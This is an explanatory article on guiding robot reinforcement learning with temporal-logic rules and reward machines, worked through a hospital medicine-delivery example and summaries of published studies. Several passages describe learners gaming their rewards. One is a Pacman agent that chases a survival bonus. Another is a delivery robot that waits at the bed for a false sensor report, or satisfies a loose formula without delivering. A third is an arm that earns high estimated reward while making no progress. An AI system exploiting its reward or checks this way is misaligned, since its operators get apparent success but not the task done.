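# Combining explicit rules with reinforcement learning in robots

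## Why robots learn hard tasks slowly, and what a rule adds

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. People have to define what counts as success, but not how to achieve it. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a survey of work that combines reinforcement learning with formal logic, note that learners usually need millions of interactions even for relatively simple problems. A simulator can easily run that many, but a physical robot cannot. *WorldSample* (2026), a paper on real-robot learning, identifies the cost of physical trial and error as the fundamental bottleneck for robots that handle objects.

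Robots spend many trials learning some things that their designers already know. A rule states explicitly, in a formal language, what the robot should achieve, avoid, or do in a particular order. Combining rules with reinforcement learning means using that knowledge during training and letting the robot learn the rest by trial and error.

Suppose a delivery robot on a hospital ward must fetch medicine from a cupboard, then bring it to a patient's bed. It must never enter a bay whose curtain is closed.

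### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step, the robot's *state* is the square of the ward floor it stands on and whether it carries the medicine. It chooses an *action*, a move of one square north, south, east or west. The action leads to a new state and a reward, here 1 when the medicine arrives at the bed and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the learned mapping from what the robot observes to what it does. A *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, reduces later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a delivery nine steps later counts for 0.9^9, about 0.39, so a policy that takes a longer route scores lower than a direct one. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the current reward and r₁ is the next.

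Many algorithms get there through *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known of these algorithms, starts with a table of guesses, often all zero, and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how much new experience overrides the old estimate. The ward robot receives r = 0 until it first reaches the bed with the medicine, so every entry in its table stays at 0 until then. If α is 1, the first success changes only the entry for the last move, to 1. The next time the robot makes the move before that, that earlier move's entry becomes 0.9. Value spreads backwards from the bed in this way, one move at a time.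 Other algorithms spread it faster, but they also have no value to spread before the first success.

A *sparse reward* is one that comes only on success, so most attempts teach the robot nothing. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which deals with real robots that learn from a yes-or-no success signal, likewise notes that such a signal gives exploration very little direction.

The update also relies on the *Markov assumption*, that the present state contains everything relevant to the decision. This assumption fails if the robot's state omits its cargo. In the corridor outside the cupboard, an empty robot should turn in and a loaded one should drive on, but the table would have only one entry for both situations, and more training would not fix that. The rule against entering the curtained bay creates a similar problem. If a delivery earns its reward only when the robot has stayed out of the bay the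 whole way, the state must also record whether the robot has been inside.

### Hard to learn and hard to judge

"Hard case" covers two unrelated difficulties. A task can be hard to learn because trial and error seldom solves it by chance, and a situation can be hard to judge because norms (ethical, social or legal obligations, prohibitions and permissions) conflict or have exceptions.

Suppose a patient collapses behind the closed curtain, three squares away, and the robot is carrying the medicine she needs. Driving at random, the robot would find the way in about once in 4^3 = 64 tries, so it has hardly anything to learn about the route. Trial and error cannot settle whether the robot may go in, because whoever wrote the reward has already decided that. In an ordinary delivery across a large ward, by contrast, nobody disputes what the robot should do, but it may take a very long time to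 learn how.

### What chance costs

Suppose a delivery takes ten moves, with four actions to choose from each time, and only one sequence works. A robot that chooses at random succeeds once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 tries on average. At a minute per try, it would drive nonstop for about two years before its first reward.

A second reward can be added at the cupboard, the halfway point, five moves in. Random driving reaches the cupboard once in 4^5 = 1,024 tries. If the robot can reliably repeat the first half after learning it, the second half takes about another 1,024 tries, for a total of 2 × 4^5 = 2,048 tries, or 34 hours. More generally, with b actions, n moves and k equal stages, the number of tries falls from b^n to k × b^(n/k). The saving is large because splitting the task into k stages divides the exponent by k.

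This arithmetic is crude and errs in both directions. For one thing, it assumes that the learner explores at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) analyses an N by N grid in which an agent drops one row per step, moving left or right. A chest stands in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs about 2^N episodes, or roughly 10^15 for N = 50. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds otherwise, and goes right wherever it has learned which action does that, needs at most N. The exponential number of episodes therefore comes from the way of exploring as much as from the task. But this agent starts with a map and lacks only the contents of the chest and the meaning of its two actions in each cell,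 whereas a robot on a new ward knows much less.

Simpler changes also help. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) repeated each randomly chosen action for a random length of time, which improved exploration on a large set of tasks. This might suit a corridor, where one lucky choice of "east" could move the robot ten steps. Real tasks also tend to have many successful routes, and a robot can often undo a wrong turn.

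Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. A robot arm moves continuously, whereas the ward robot has only four moves. The phrase "repeats reliably" leaves out the practice needed to turn a first success into a dependable skill. Starting positions also vary. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated task with a nut in which one learning method reached 84% success from a narrow range of starting positions and 0% from a broad one. A related method, in which a human operator takes over when things go wrong, ended at 94% and 2% (a single run each). Another method reached 86% on the broad range without a formal rule, by using human demonstrations and corrections and starting new episodes where the policy had failed or had not yet been. Rules therefore have competitors, and comparing them only with blind trial and error overstates their advantage.

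### Does a reward on the way help in practice?

Intermediate rewards can speed up learning, but by less than the arithmetic suggests, and badly chosen ones do harm. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained a Q-learner on a small Pacman game, in which the player must eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it. The reward was +10 for winning and −10 for losing. The four versions differed only in the extra rewards, and the table shows the share of games won after different numbers of training episodes.

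| Extra reward | 500 episodes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet, 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

After 1,000 episodes, the learner with pellet rewards usually wins, while the learner without them almost never does. By 1,500 episodes, the learner without them has nearly caught up. The pellet rewards therefore speed up learning by some hundreds of episodes, far short of a 512-fold gain, and hardly change the final performance. The survival reward, which sounds just as sensible, ruined the result because the learner dodged the ghost but neglected the food and was eventually caught.

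Zhai and colleagues' explanation depends on whether the learner can collect the same reward more than once. It can eat each pellet only once, but it earns a reward for survival at every step. They prove that, in tasks without randomness, it helps to reward "one-way" subgoals, which a learner can visit at most once per episode. If every route passes the same subgoals in the same order, the number of rounds of calculation needed to find a successful policy falls from the length of the whole route to the longest gap between rewarded states. In their grid example it falls from 8 to 3. Each round is a calculation over a known map, so the result does not translate directly into hours of robot time. If different routes pass different subgoals, the learner may settle for a route that is not the shortest. On the ward, a robot that is rewarded for every pick-up from the cupboard, and is able to put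 the medicine back, could earn more by repeating the pick-up than by delivering the medicine.

There is also evidence from physical robots. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, trained a model to estimate task progress from camera images, and rewarded robot arms for increases in that estimate. After 30 minutes of training, average success on three precise insertion tasks was 60.0%, against 23.3% with a reward for success only. On three easier handling tasks, it was 90.0% against 66.7%. Each figure rests on three training runs per task. In another test, the robot learned to insert a plug in 15 minutes instead of about 45, but with only one run per method. The model learned to estimate progress from about 20,000 hours of recorded demonstrations plus annotated robot runs, without using logic. The experiment therefore supports giving feedback during a task in general, but does not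 show whether a written rule can supply feedback of the same quality.

### Three kinds of help, and one kind of burden

Besides giving feedback, the ward rule can supply memory and narrow the choice of actions. It helps to distinguish these three functions, because a gain attributed to "the rule" may come from an experiment that tested any combination of them.

A rule can provide feedback before the robot finishes a task. Software called a reward machine tracks how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled and rewards the robot for each completed stage. The robot then starts learning sooner, provided that each stage is a step toward the goal.

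Memory is the record that the robot has picked up the medicine, or has been inside the bay. Without this record, a robot that senses only its position cannot represent the right policy. Memory alone does not reduce the million tries, because the reward still comes only at the end. Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can also double the number of Q-values to learn. A robot with a sensor in its tray gains nothing from also recording its cargo in memory.

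A rule that removes actions leaves the robot with fewer things to try. If a rule struck out one of the four actions at every step, a robot choosing at random would make ten correct moves in a row once in 3^10 = 59,049 tries on average, about eighteen times sooner than without the rule. The ban on the curtained bay helps much less because it removes an action only on the squares next to the bay. The effect also depends on how engineers enforce the ban, since a shield blocks the forbidden move outright, while a constraint limits how much the robot is expected to violate the rule but leaves the move available.

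The same ban can make the task harder to learn. Suppose the ten-move route ran through the bay, and the shortest permitted detour takes fourteen moves. By the same crude arithmetic, a robot moving at random now needs 4^14 = 268,435,456 tries, 256 times as many as before. A cupboard reward halfway along the detour reduces this to 2 × 4^7 = 32,768, which is still sixteen times the 2,048 needed by the robot that cuts through the bay. The rule therefore speeds up learning compared with a robot that must also respect the curtain but has no cupboard reward. Compared with a robot that may ignore the curtain, the result depends on the lengths of the two routes. Ethical and legal norms are usually imposed to restrict what the robot does, not to shorten its training.

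### Forerunners in the 1990s

The two main ways of passing knowledge to a learner, through its rewards and through direct instruction, are both about thirty years old. Mataric (1994) used rewards in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*. In her experiments, up to four wheeled robots collected pucks and carried them to a home region. Each robot chose among four ready-made behaviours, such as wandering and homing, based on four true-or-false conditions, such as "have puck" and "at home". It therefore had to learn a table of only 64 entries, but it had to do so in a noisy room where the robots kept getting in each other's way.

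She compared three reward schemes, running twenty 15-minute trials of each, and measured how closely the robots' learned behavior matched a policy she had derived by hand. With a single reward for bringing a puck home, the robots learned at most a third of that policy. With rewards for several events, including picking up a puck, they learned at least half. When she added continuous rewards for progress, such as getting closer to home with a puck, they learned at least two thirds. The differences may not be due to the rewards alone, because the single-reward robots used Q-learning and the others used a simpler method that just added up rewards.

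In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a human observer instruct the learner by occasionally writing suggestions in a simple programming language, along the lines of "if an enemy is near and to the west, move east". Their system inserted these suggestions directly into the neural network that estimated Q-values. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at whatever stage of training the observer gave it. The setting was much easier than Mataric's, though. The example in course notes from Kansas State University (2000) is an agent learning to play a video game. Later training could also refine the advice, which is useful when the adviser may be wrong but unacceptable when the instruction is to stay out of a patient's bay.

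## Writing the rule in logic and linking it to the robot's sensors

To check a run against the ward rule (fetch the medicine, then reach the bed, and never enter a curtained bay), a computer needs precise definitions of "then" and "never", and a way to tell from sensor readings whether the robot has the medicine. Temporal logic provides the definitions. A *labelling function* handles the sensor readings. It is software that turns them into the true-or-false facts used in the rule.

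### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of steps, each with the set of facts true at that step. The ward robot needs three facts: m (medicine in hand), b (at the bed) and c (inside a bay with a closed curtain). If the robot picks up the medicine at the third step and reaches the bed at the fifth, the run is {}, {}, {m}, {m}, {m, b}.

Formulas combine facts with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and a few operators for time. Below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

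| Formula | Name | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step i or later |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step i and every later step |

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. In this notation the ward rule is

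F(m ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c

The first half requires the robot to have the medicine at some step and to visit the bed at that step or later. The second half forbids the robot from being in the closed bay at any step.

A robot that picks up the medicine, puts it back and drives to the bed empty-handed also satisfies the formula, because m has to be true only once. The formula F(m ∧ b), "at some step the robot is at the bed with the medicine", fixes this flaw. The looser formula is the more useful example here because it splits the task into two stages and because the flaw matters again once the sensors make mistakes.

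LTL originally described only runs that never end. Deliveries end, so robot learning often uses LTLf, which has the same operators but describes finite runs. In LTLf, "always" means until the last step, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. This changes the meaning of some formulas considerably. For example, G F b requires the robot to return to the bed again and again on an endless run, but on a finite run it requires only that the robot be at the bed at the last step.

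### From formula to automaton

An automaton tracks how far a run has fulfilled the rule. One way to build it is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. A fact is either true or false at the current step. F φ is satisfied if φ is true now, and otherwise carries over unchanged. G φ carries over if φ is true now, and otherwise fails permanently.

Applied to the ward rule, this gives:

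1. While the robot has neither the medicine nor entered a closed bay, the whole formula F(m ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c carries over.
2. When m becomes true, only F b ∧ G ¬c remains. (The robot could also pick up the medicine a second time, but any run that does so and then reaches the bed satisfies F b anyway.)
3. When b then becomes true, only G ¬c remains.
4. If c is true at any step, G ¬c fails, and nothing the robot does later can repair it.

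No further step produces a new remainder, so the automaton has four stages. The table shows where each stage leads.

| Stage | Still to satisfy | If only m is true | If only b is true | If m and b are true | If c is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | F(m ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | Delivering | Fetching | Delivered | Violated |
| Delivering | F b ∧ G ¬c | Delivering | Delivered | Delivered | Violated |
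| Delivered | G ¬c | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Violated |
| Violated | nothing can help | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A run satisfies the rule if it ends in the Delivered stage. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a machine with the same structure for a simulated office robot that must fetch coffee, take it to an office and avoid certain squares.

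The automaton's current stage provides the memory that the ward robot lacked in the corridor outside the cupboard. Attaching a reward to each transition turns the automaton into a reward machine.

Programs such as LTLf2DFA convert the formula to an automaton automatically, but in the worst case the number of stages grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Ten deliveries in a fixed order need eleven stages. If the robot can make them in any order, the automaton needs 2^10 = 1,024 stages, because it has to record which beds the robot has already served.

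### Which rules can trials teach?

A learner can follow such an automaton and still have no guarantee of finding a good policy. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high probability and from a finite amount of experience, only if the formula's truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. For any other formula, no algorithm can offer this guarantee in every environment.

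Suppose, for example, that the bed lies behind two jammed doors, and the rule is F b with no time limit. One door opens with probability p at each push, and the other never opens. A robot that keeps pushing the door that can open will eventually get through with probability 1. Now let p be one in a million and let the robot practise with 1,000 pushes. Even if it spends them all on the door that can open, there is about a 99.9% chance that the door stays shut, so the robot has almost certainly learned nothing about which door to choose. More practice does not restore the guarantee, because for any number of pushes fixed in advance, p could be so small that the door would probably still stay shut.

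Prohibitions have the same problem. If the robot slips into the closed bay once in every million steps on some patch of floor, that patch will almost certainly look safe in training, but a robot that keeps crossing it forever will eventually break G ¬c.

With a limit of 20 steps, the problem disappears. The right door then opens with a probability of at most 20 in a million, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 0.00002. Differences too rare to show up in training therefore have a negligible effect on the chance of success. The limit must be a fixed number, because switching from LTL to LTLf does not solve the two-door problem if runs can be arbitrarily long.

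Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.00003 of its value, so distant rewards hardly matter. But discounting also changes the goal. A route that delivers in ten moves with 90% reliability is worth 0.9 × 0.9^9 = 0.35, and one that always delivers but takes twenty moves is worth 0.9^19 = 0.14. The discounted learner chooses the first route, although the second satisfies the rule more often.

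The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and many robots will never meet a door that opens only once in a million pushes. An engineer who knows that every door opens at least once in 100 pushes can also calculate how much practice is enough.

### What a wrong label does

A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of facts that are true in it. On the ward, the robot could determine m from a scale in its tray, b from its position on the map, and c from its position and a camera image of the curtain. Most methods that learn from formal rules assume that L is given and makes no mistakes.

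Suppose the detector for m wrongly reports "medicine in hand" in 5% of the steps in which the robot is empty-handed. If the errors are independent, a robot that stays empty-handed for 20 steps has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of at least one false advance from Fetching to Delivering. If the robot picks up the medicine at the tenth step, only the first nine steps count, and the chance is still 37%.

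The automaton cannot return from Delivering to an earlier state, so after one false report the robot can drive to the bed empty and collect the reward. Training can even reinforce this behavior. A robot that goes straight to the bed and waits there needs 20 steps on average before the detector errs and the delivery counts as complete. If the trip to the cupboard takes much longer than that, the robot earns more reward by waiting than by fetching.

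To bring the share of spoiled runs down from 64% to 5%, the detector could err in only 0.26% of steps, about one in 390. It is easier to require two reports in a row. The run has 19 pairs of neighbouring steps, and both reports in a pair are wrong with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so fewer than 4.8% of runs contain a false advance. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a camera that mistakes a reflection for a medicine box will probably do so again in the next frame.

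The stricter formula F(m ∧ b) also helps. It doesn't require a record that the robot once had the medicine, so a false report in the corridor has no effect after that step. Only an error at the bed can falsely mark the delivery as complete. The formula doesn't stop the robot from waiting at the bed for such an error. Preventing that would require a better detector or a nurse to confirm receipt.

### Beliefs instead of stages

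A program can also account for the errors by treating the stage as uncertain. Parac and colleagues compute how likely a reported event is to be real from the sensor's error rates and the rarity of the event. In their example, two squares in a grid of 108 contain a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. A report of coffee then has only a 65% chance of being true, because the robot spends most of its time on squares without coffee, where a 1% error rate produces many false reports. If the sensor were right 95% of the time, the chance would be 26%.

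After such a report, their robot assigns a probability of about 65% to the stage "has coffee" and 35% to "still fetching", and its policy takes these probabilities as input. Their system, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine from noisy recordings. It draws ten definite versions of each recording according to the probabilities, then searches for a simple machine that fits most of them. However, it requires the outcome of each run (success, failure or neither) to be known for certain.

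In the simulated office, Parac and colleagues tested three tasks on randomly generated maps with sensor reports that were 100%, 90% or 80% trustworthy. Except on the hardest task at 80%, Prob-IRM eventually did about as well as a robot with a correct hand-written machine, though it took longer. An earlier method that ignores noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with faulty ones. A neural network with memory but no machine did not reliably solve the tasks at any noise level.

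These noise levels are milder than they sound because a sensor whose reports are 80% trustworthy can err in only about 0.5% of steps when the event is as rare as reaching the coffee machine. That is a tenth of the ward detector's error rate. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. Prob-IRM also did worse on longer sequences. With 80% trustworthy reports, it handled up to three locations, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five.

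Repeated errors also distort the belief. When the robot in the coffee example stays on the same square for two more steps and gets the same report each time, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 96%. This happens because the update counts every report as new evidence, even though the repeats add no information. Parac and colleagues saw little practical harm from this in their simulations. The effect could be worse on a ward, where a robot may stand for minutes in front of the same misleading reflection.

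### Learning what the symbols mean

Everything so far assumes that a detector already exists. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a way to learn one from labelled recordings. The program trains a classifier for each symbol and learns to estimate how close the robot is to making that symbol true or false. It then combines these estimates for whatever reward machine the user writes, taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or".

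This saves a great deal of data, because the three facts in the ward example allow 2^(2^3) = 256 logically different conditions, but the program needs only six progress estimates, two per fact. Combining these estimates gives only an approximation, because a robot may be close to the medicine and fairly close to the bed but still far from achieving both at once.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. They steered the arm by hand to record 350 runs, none of which involved more than one box. The robot then had to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn, and it succeeded in essentially every test. In another task, it had to lift the green box, first uncovering it if a closed drawer hid it, and it succeeded 61% of the time. Three other methods, which learned from the same recordings without breaking the tasks down into symbols, scored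 zero on all the arm tasks. One of them had learned a faulty reward estimate, and the robot earned high estimated reward while making almost no progress.

Without the progress estimates, the arm also scored zero. The learned classifiers alone left the reward sparse, because random movements almost never lift a box and so almost never change a symbol.

Li and colleagues labelled the 350 recordings with their own labelling program, so the experiment did not remove hand-written labels altogether. It shows that labels for a limited set of recordings can be enough, and that the robot does not need the labelling program during later training. People could label real recordings instead, but their mistakes would enter the classifiers, and the experiment did not test how much that matters.

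### Conditions on the raw state

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, do without a separate labelling function. Their machines place conditions directly on the numbers that describe the robot's state. In place of "at the bed", a transition might require 7 ≤ x < 8 and 2 ≤ y < 3. (Signal temporal logic also works with measured quantities, but it scores how closely a movement meets a condition.)

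Given the right machine, the method produced exactly the same learning curves as ordinary reward machines, as expected, because the conditions contain the same information as correct labels. The program can also find the machine itself. It starts with a one-stage machine and compares the rewards that this machine predicts with those the robot receives. After each mismatch, a constraint solver looks for the smallest machine, including the boundaries of each region, that fits all the mismatched runs so far.

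In one simulated task, the robot visited two offices in order and returned to its starting point. On a grid, the program found a machine equivalent to the true one, and the robot learned an optimal policy. On a continuous map of 15 by 11 units, the inferred boundaries of the first office were off by at most about 0.002 units, and the policy was good but not optimal. Ordinary Q-learning did poorly on these tasks, as did a neural network that received the last 100 states.

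The approach suits facts that depend on a few exact measurements. "At the bed" can be defined as a box on the map, and "medicine in hand" could be a threshold on the tray's scale. "Curtain closed" is harder to define because no simple interval of pixel values corresponds to a closed curtain. A faulty position sensor would trigger the wrong transition, just as a faulty label would. Krug and Neider's experiments did not test this, because they gave the robot its exact position.

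### Where the rule comes from

An engineer can write a prohibition before the robot has ever broken it, whereas methods that infer rules from rewards need examples of failure. Prob-IRM, for example, learns which squares to avoid from runs that ended badly, so a ward robot would have to enter closed bays during training to learn that it must not. When a rule protects patients, this is a strong reason to write it by hand or to confine the violations to a simulator. But an engineer can make the kind of mistake in F(m ∧ F b), a clear formula that permits something nobody wanted.

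A rule learned from recorded runs can also be incomplete. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful run therefore includes both places, and the simplest machine that fits the recordings checks only for the office. If someone opened a second door to the office, that machine would accept runs that skip the coffee machine.

An expert's behaviour can reveal the stages of a task even when nobody records rewards or labels. An expert driving the ward robot turns in at the cupboard when the robot is empty and drives on when it is loaded. An observer who sees only positions can conclude that the histories leading to these two actions belong to different stages, because the expert acts differently on the same square. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) expresses this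 inference as a logic problem and uses a solver to find both the automaton and the labels. On a 4 by 4 grid, the method recovered both a patrol of four rooms and a pick-up and drop-off task with a danger zone. The results were exact except for the names of the stages and labels.

The method needed a lot of memory and computing time for so small a world. For the patrol, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs that had to end in different stages, and these took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues cut this to 0.15 gigabytes by choosing only the most informative pairs, which also halved the computing time to about an hour. They also assume that the layout and the effects of each action are known, and that the program can look up how likely the expert is to choose each action after any history. A few recorded deliveries would give only rough estimates of those probabilities.

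Demonstrations can also yield advice about single actions. In the 2026 workshop paper *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*, Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli inferred LTLf rules for a simulated rover that checks rocks and collects the valuable ones. They converted the rules into automata and made the learner favour actions that advanced the automata. This method beat Q-learning without advice on grids of three sizes, most clearly on the larger ones. Advice without a temporal part did worse than no advice.

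The inferred rules are odd. One amounts to "if the rover will eventually check a rock from a distance, always move down". The demonstrator never checked rocks from a distance, so its runs satisfied this rule however the rover moved. Several of the movement rules encode this habit of not checking from a distance in different ways. All but one of the rules classified every training run correctly, and all of them classified every test run correctly. This means only that they separate good runs from bad ones, and an engineer who read them as driving instructions would be misled.

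Language models can draft an automaton from an English description. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model do this for their gridworld tasks, such as visiting coloured shapes in a given order, and it produced the reward machines without any training on that world. The tasks used only five symbols, all with obvious names, and the test did not extend to the robot arm. Drafting saves the engineer from learning the notation, which is a real convenience, but someone still has to check the draft and supply the labels. A model could easily turn "fetch the medicine and bring it to the bed" into F(m ∧ F b). (Language models can also write reward code directly, without an automaton.)

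### When the rule is too coarse

A correct rule can still give the learner too little help. Suppose the region marked "at the cupboard" includes an alcove where the robot gets stuck. The robot completes the first stage by driving into the alcove and then can never complete the second.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, developed a program, AutoSpec, that repairs such rules from the robot's own runs. It works with SpectRL, a small language whose formulas combine "achieve", "ensuring", "or" and a semicolon for "then". The ward rule becomes (achieve m; achieve b) ensuring "outside closed bays". SpectRL formulas translate into a map of regions, in which each link is a task of getting from one region to the next without leaving the safe area. When the robot keeps failing on a link, AutoSpec tries four repairs in turn:

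- It trims the target region to the part that the robot has actually reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe area. In two nine-room tests, these changes raised success from 15% to 85% and from 30% to 75%.
- It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which raised success from 20% to 90% on a long route.
- It restricts the starting region to the side from which runs succeeded. Success rose from 40% to 80%.
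- It looks for a detour through another region already on the map, which opened a route where the direct one never worked.

In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, the repairs together raised the average success rate over five runs from about 20% to about 60%. Training took about 390 seconds instead of 240, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the repaired rule also satisfies the original, so a repair cannot permit a trip through the closed bay. But the repaired rule may exclude good runs, and the guarantee holds even for a rule that no run could satisfy, which is why AutoSpec tests each repair by training on it. AutoSpec also does not correct a rule that differs from what its writer intended. A robot that has learned to deliver nothing under F(m ∧ F b) still satisfies the rule as written, so AutoSpec finds no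 failing link to repair.

Most of the repairs need some successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired AutoSpec with a learner that spread its practice over all links at once, several links had no successes, and AutoSpec could not improve them. In the same 100-room world, a learner that practised the links one after another produced enough successful runs for AutoSpec to use, and the success rate rose from almost zero to about 60%.

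## Rewarding each completed stage of a rule

The automaton for the ward rule tracks the robot's progress but contains no rewards, so a reinforcement learner has nothing to maximize. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) add them. They argue that robots do not perceive reward in the world, so somebody has to program it, and that most learners treat this program as a black box that returns a number. A learner that can see the program's stages can use them to learn faster.

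### The definition

A *reward machine* over a set P of true-or-false facts has five parts:

- U, a finite set of stages
- u₀, the stage in which every run starts
- F, a set of final stages, which end the run
- δᵤ, a function that takes the current stage and the facts that are true now, and returns the next stage
- δᵣ, a function that takes the same two inputs and returns a reward

For the ward, U contains Fetching and Delivering, u₀ is Fetching, and F contains Delivered and Violated. δᵤ is the automaton's transition table, and δᵣ returns 1 for a transition into Delivered and 0 for any other transition. Making Delivered a final stage simplifies the rule slightly, because the ban on closed bays ends once the medicine arrives.

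Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a *simple* reward machine. In their general version, each stage has its own reward function, which can also depend on the robot's raw state and action. An engineer needs that version to penalize the robot for wasting energy, for example.

A machine with one stage can express any reward that depends only on the present state and action. Adding stages lets the reward also depend on the past, but only as far as a finite number of stages can record it. For example, a machine can reward the third delivery of the day, but if the number of pick-ups has no limit, checking that it matches the number of deliveries would take an unlimited number of stages.

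### Adding the stage to the state

The ward robot learns over pairs (s, u), where s is its own state and u is the machine's current stage, which serves as the memory the robot lacked in the corridor.

Suppose the robot takes action a in the pair (s, u). The world moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the machine then moves to the stage δᵤ(u, L(s′)), where L is the labelling function. The probability of arriving at a particular pair is therefore

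P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The right-hand side contains nothing from before the present pair. Neither does the reward, δᵣ(u, L(s′)). The Markov assumption therefore holds for the pairs, provided that it holds for the robot's physical movements. Q-learning can run unchanged on a table Q(s, u, a), in which "corridor, Fetching" and "corridor, Delivering" have separate entries. On a ward of 100 squares with four actions, the table grows from 400 entries to 800. (Restraining bolts, which add rules about norms to an existing learner, use the same construction.)

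### One move, a lesson for every stage

The stage does not affect how the robot's wheels turn. After a real move from s to s′, a program can therefore look up what the same move would have led to in every other stage, and train on all of these results. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these results *counterfactual experiences*.

Suppose the cupboard drops the medicine into the tray automatically, so that m means "at the cupboard" and the robot's state is just its position. Before it has found the cupboard, the robot happens to reach the bed from the square to the west. This move earns nothing in the Fetching stage, but it would have earned 1 and ended the run in the Delivering stage, so with a learning rate of 1 the program sets Q(west of bed, Delivering, east) to 1. Through updates like this, the robot may already know the way from the cupboard to the bed when it first reaches the cupboard.

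The replayed moves follow the same probabilities as real ones, so Q-learning with counterfactual experiences still converges to the best policy if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. It takes more computing time, though, because each move requires one update per stage. The extra time is negligible for two stages but not for the 1,024 stages needed to track ten deliveries made in any order.

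The benefit of the replay depends on what the robot's state includes. If it includes a reading from the tray's scale, the program stores the lesson under "west of the bed, tray empty, Delivering", a situation that arises only after the robot has put the medicine back. A neural network might generalize the lesson to a full tray, but a table cannot. Under the stricter formula F(m ∧ b), the robot learns nothing about delivering from the mistake, because reaching the bed without the medicine completes no stage.

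Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the replay in simulation. In an office gridworld with four tasks, such as fetching coffee without stepping on the decorations, it found optimal policies much sooner than ordinary Q-learning over pairs (60 runs). The gap was larger in a crafting game with ten tasks and rarer rewards, where ordinary Q-learning made almost no progress. In a third test, a running robot with six joints had to go back and forth between two points. With replay, it averaged nine laps per run by the end of training. Without replay, the same learning algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

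The lap task suits the method unusually well, because a robot trying to reach one end will sometimes reach the other by accident, and the replay lets it learn from that. Toro Icarte and colleagues also designed a task that does not suit the method, in which the same robot had to pass four markers and reach a fifth, with a reward only at the fifth. Random movement hardly ever gets that far, so there was usually no reward to replay in any stage. The robot reached the end in about 120 steps in some runs, but unreliably.

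A hierarchical method did better there, reaching the end in under 90 steps. It trains a small policy for each transition of the machine, with a bonus for completing that transition, and a higher-level policy chooses which transition to attempt. But each small policy ignores what comes next. In the lap task, the robot ran into each turning point at full speed, overshot, and completed only about six laps. On a ward with two cupboards, such a learner would always go to the nearer one when told to fetch, even if the other was on the way to the bed.

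*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) also uses the independence of movement and stage, but its algorithm, QR-Max, learns one model of how actions move the robot and keeps it separate from what it learns about the stages. In one office gridworld comparison, QR-Max needed 160,000 samples when it had to discover the reward structure itself, while its rivals needed at least 1.4 million. A version given the reward machine in advance needed even fewer. The paper reports savings of up to two orders of magnitude over the best published alternatives, and three in one case. These tests used small worlds whose states can be listed in a table, which isn't possible for a robot arm with a camera.

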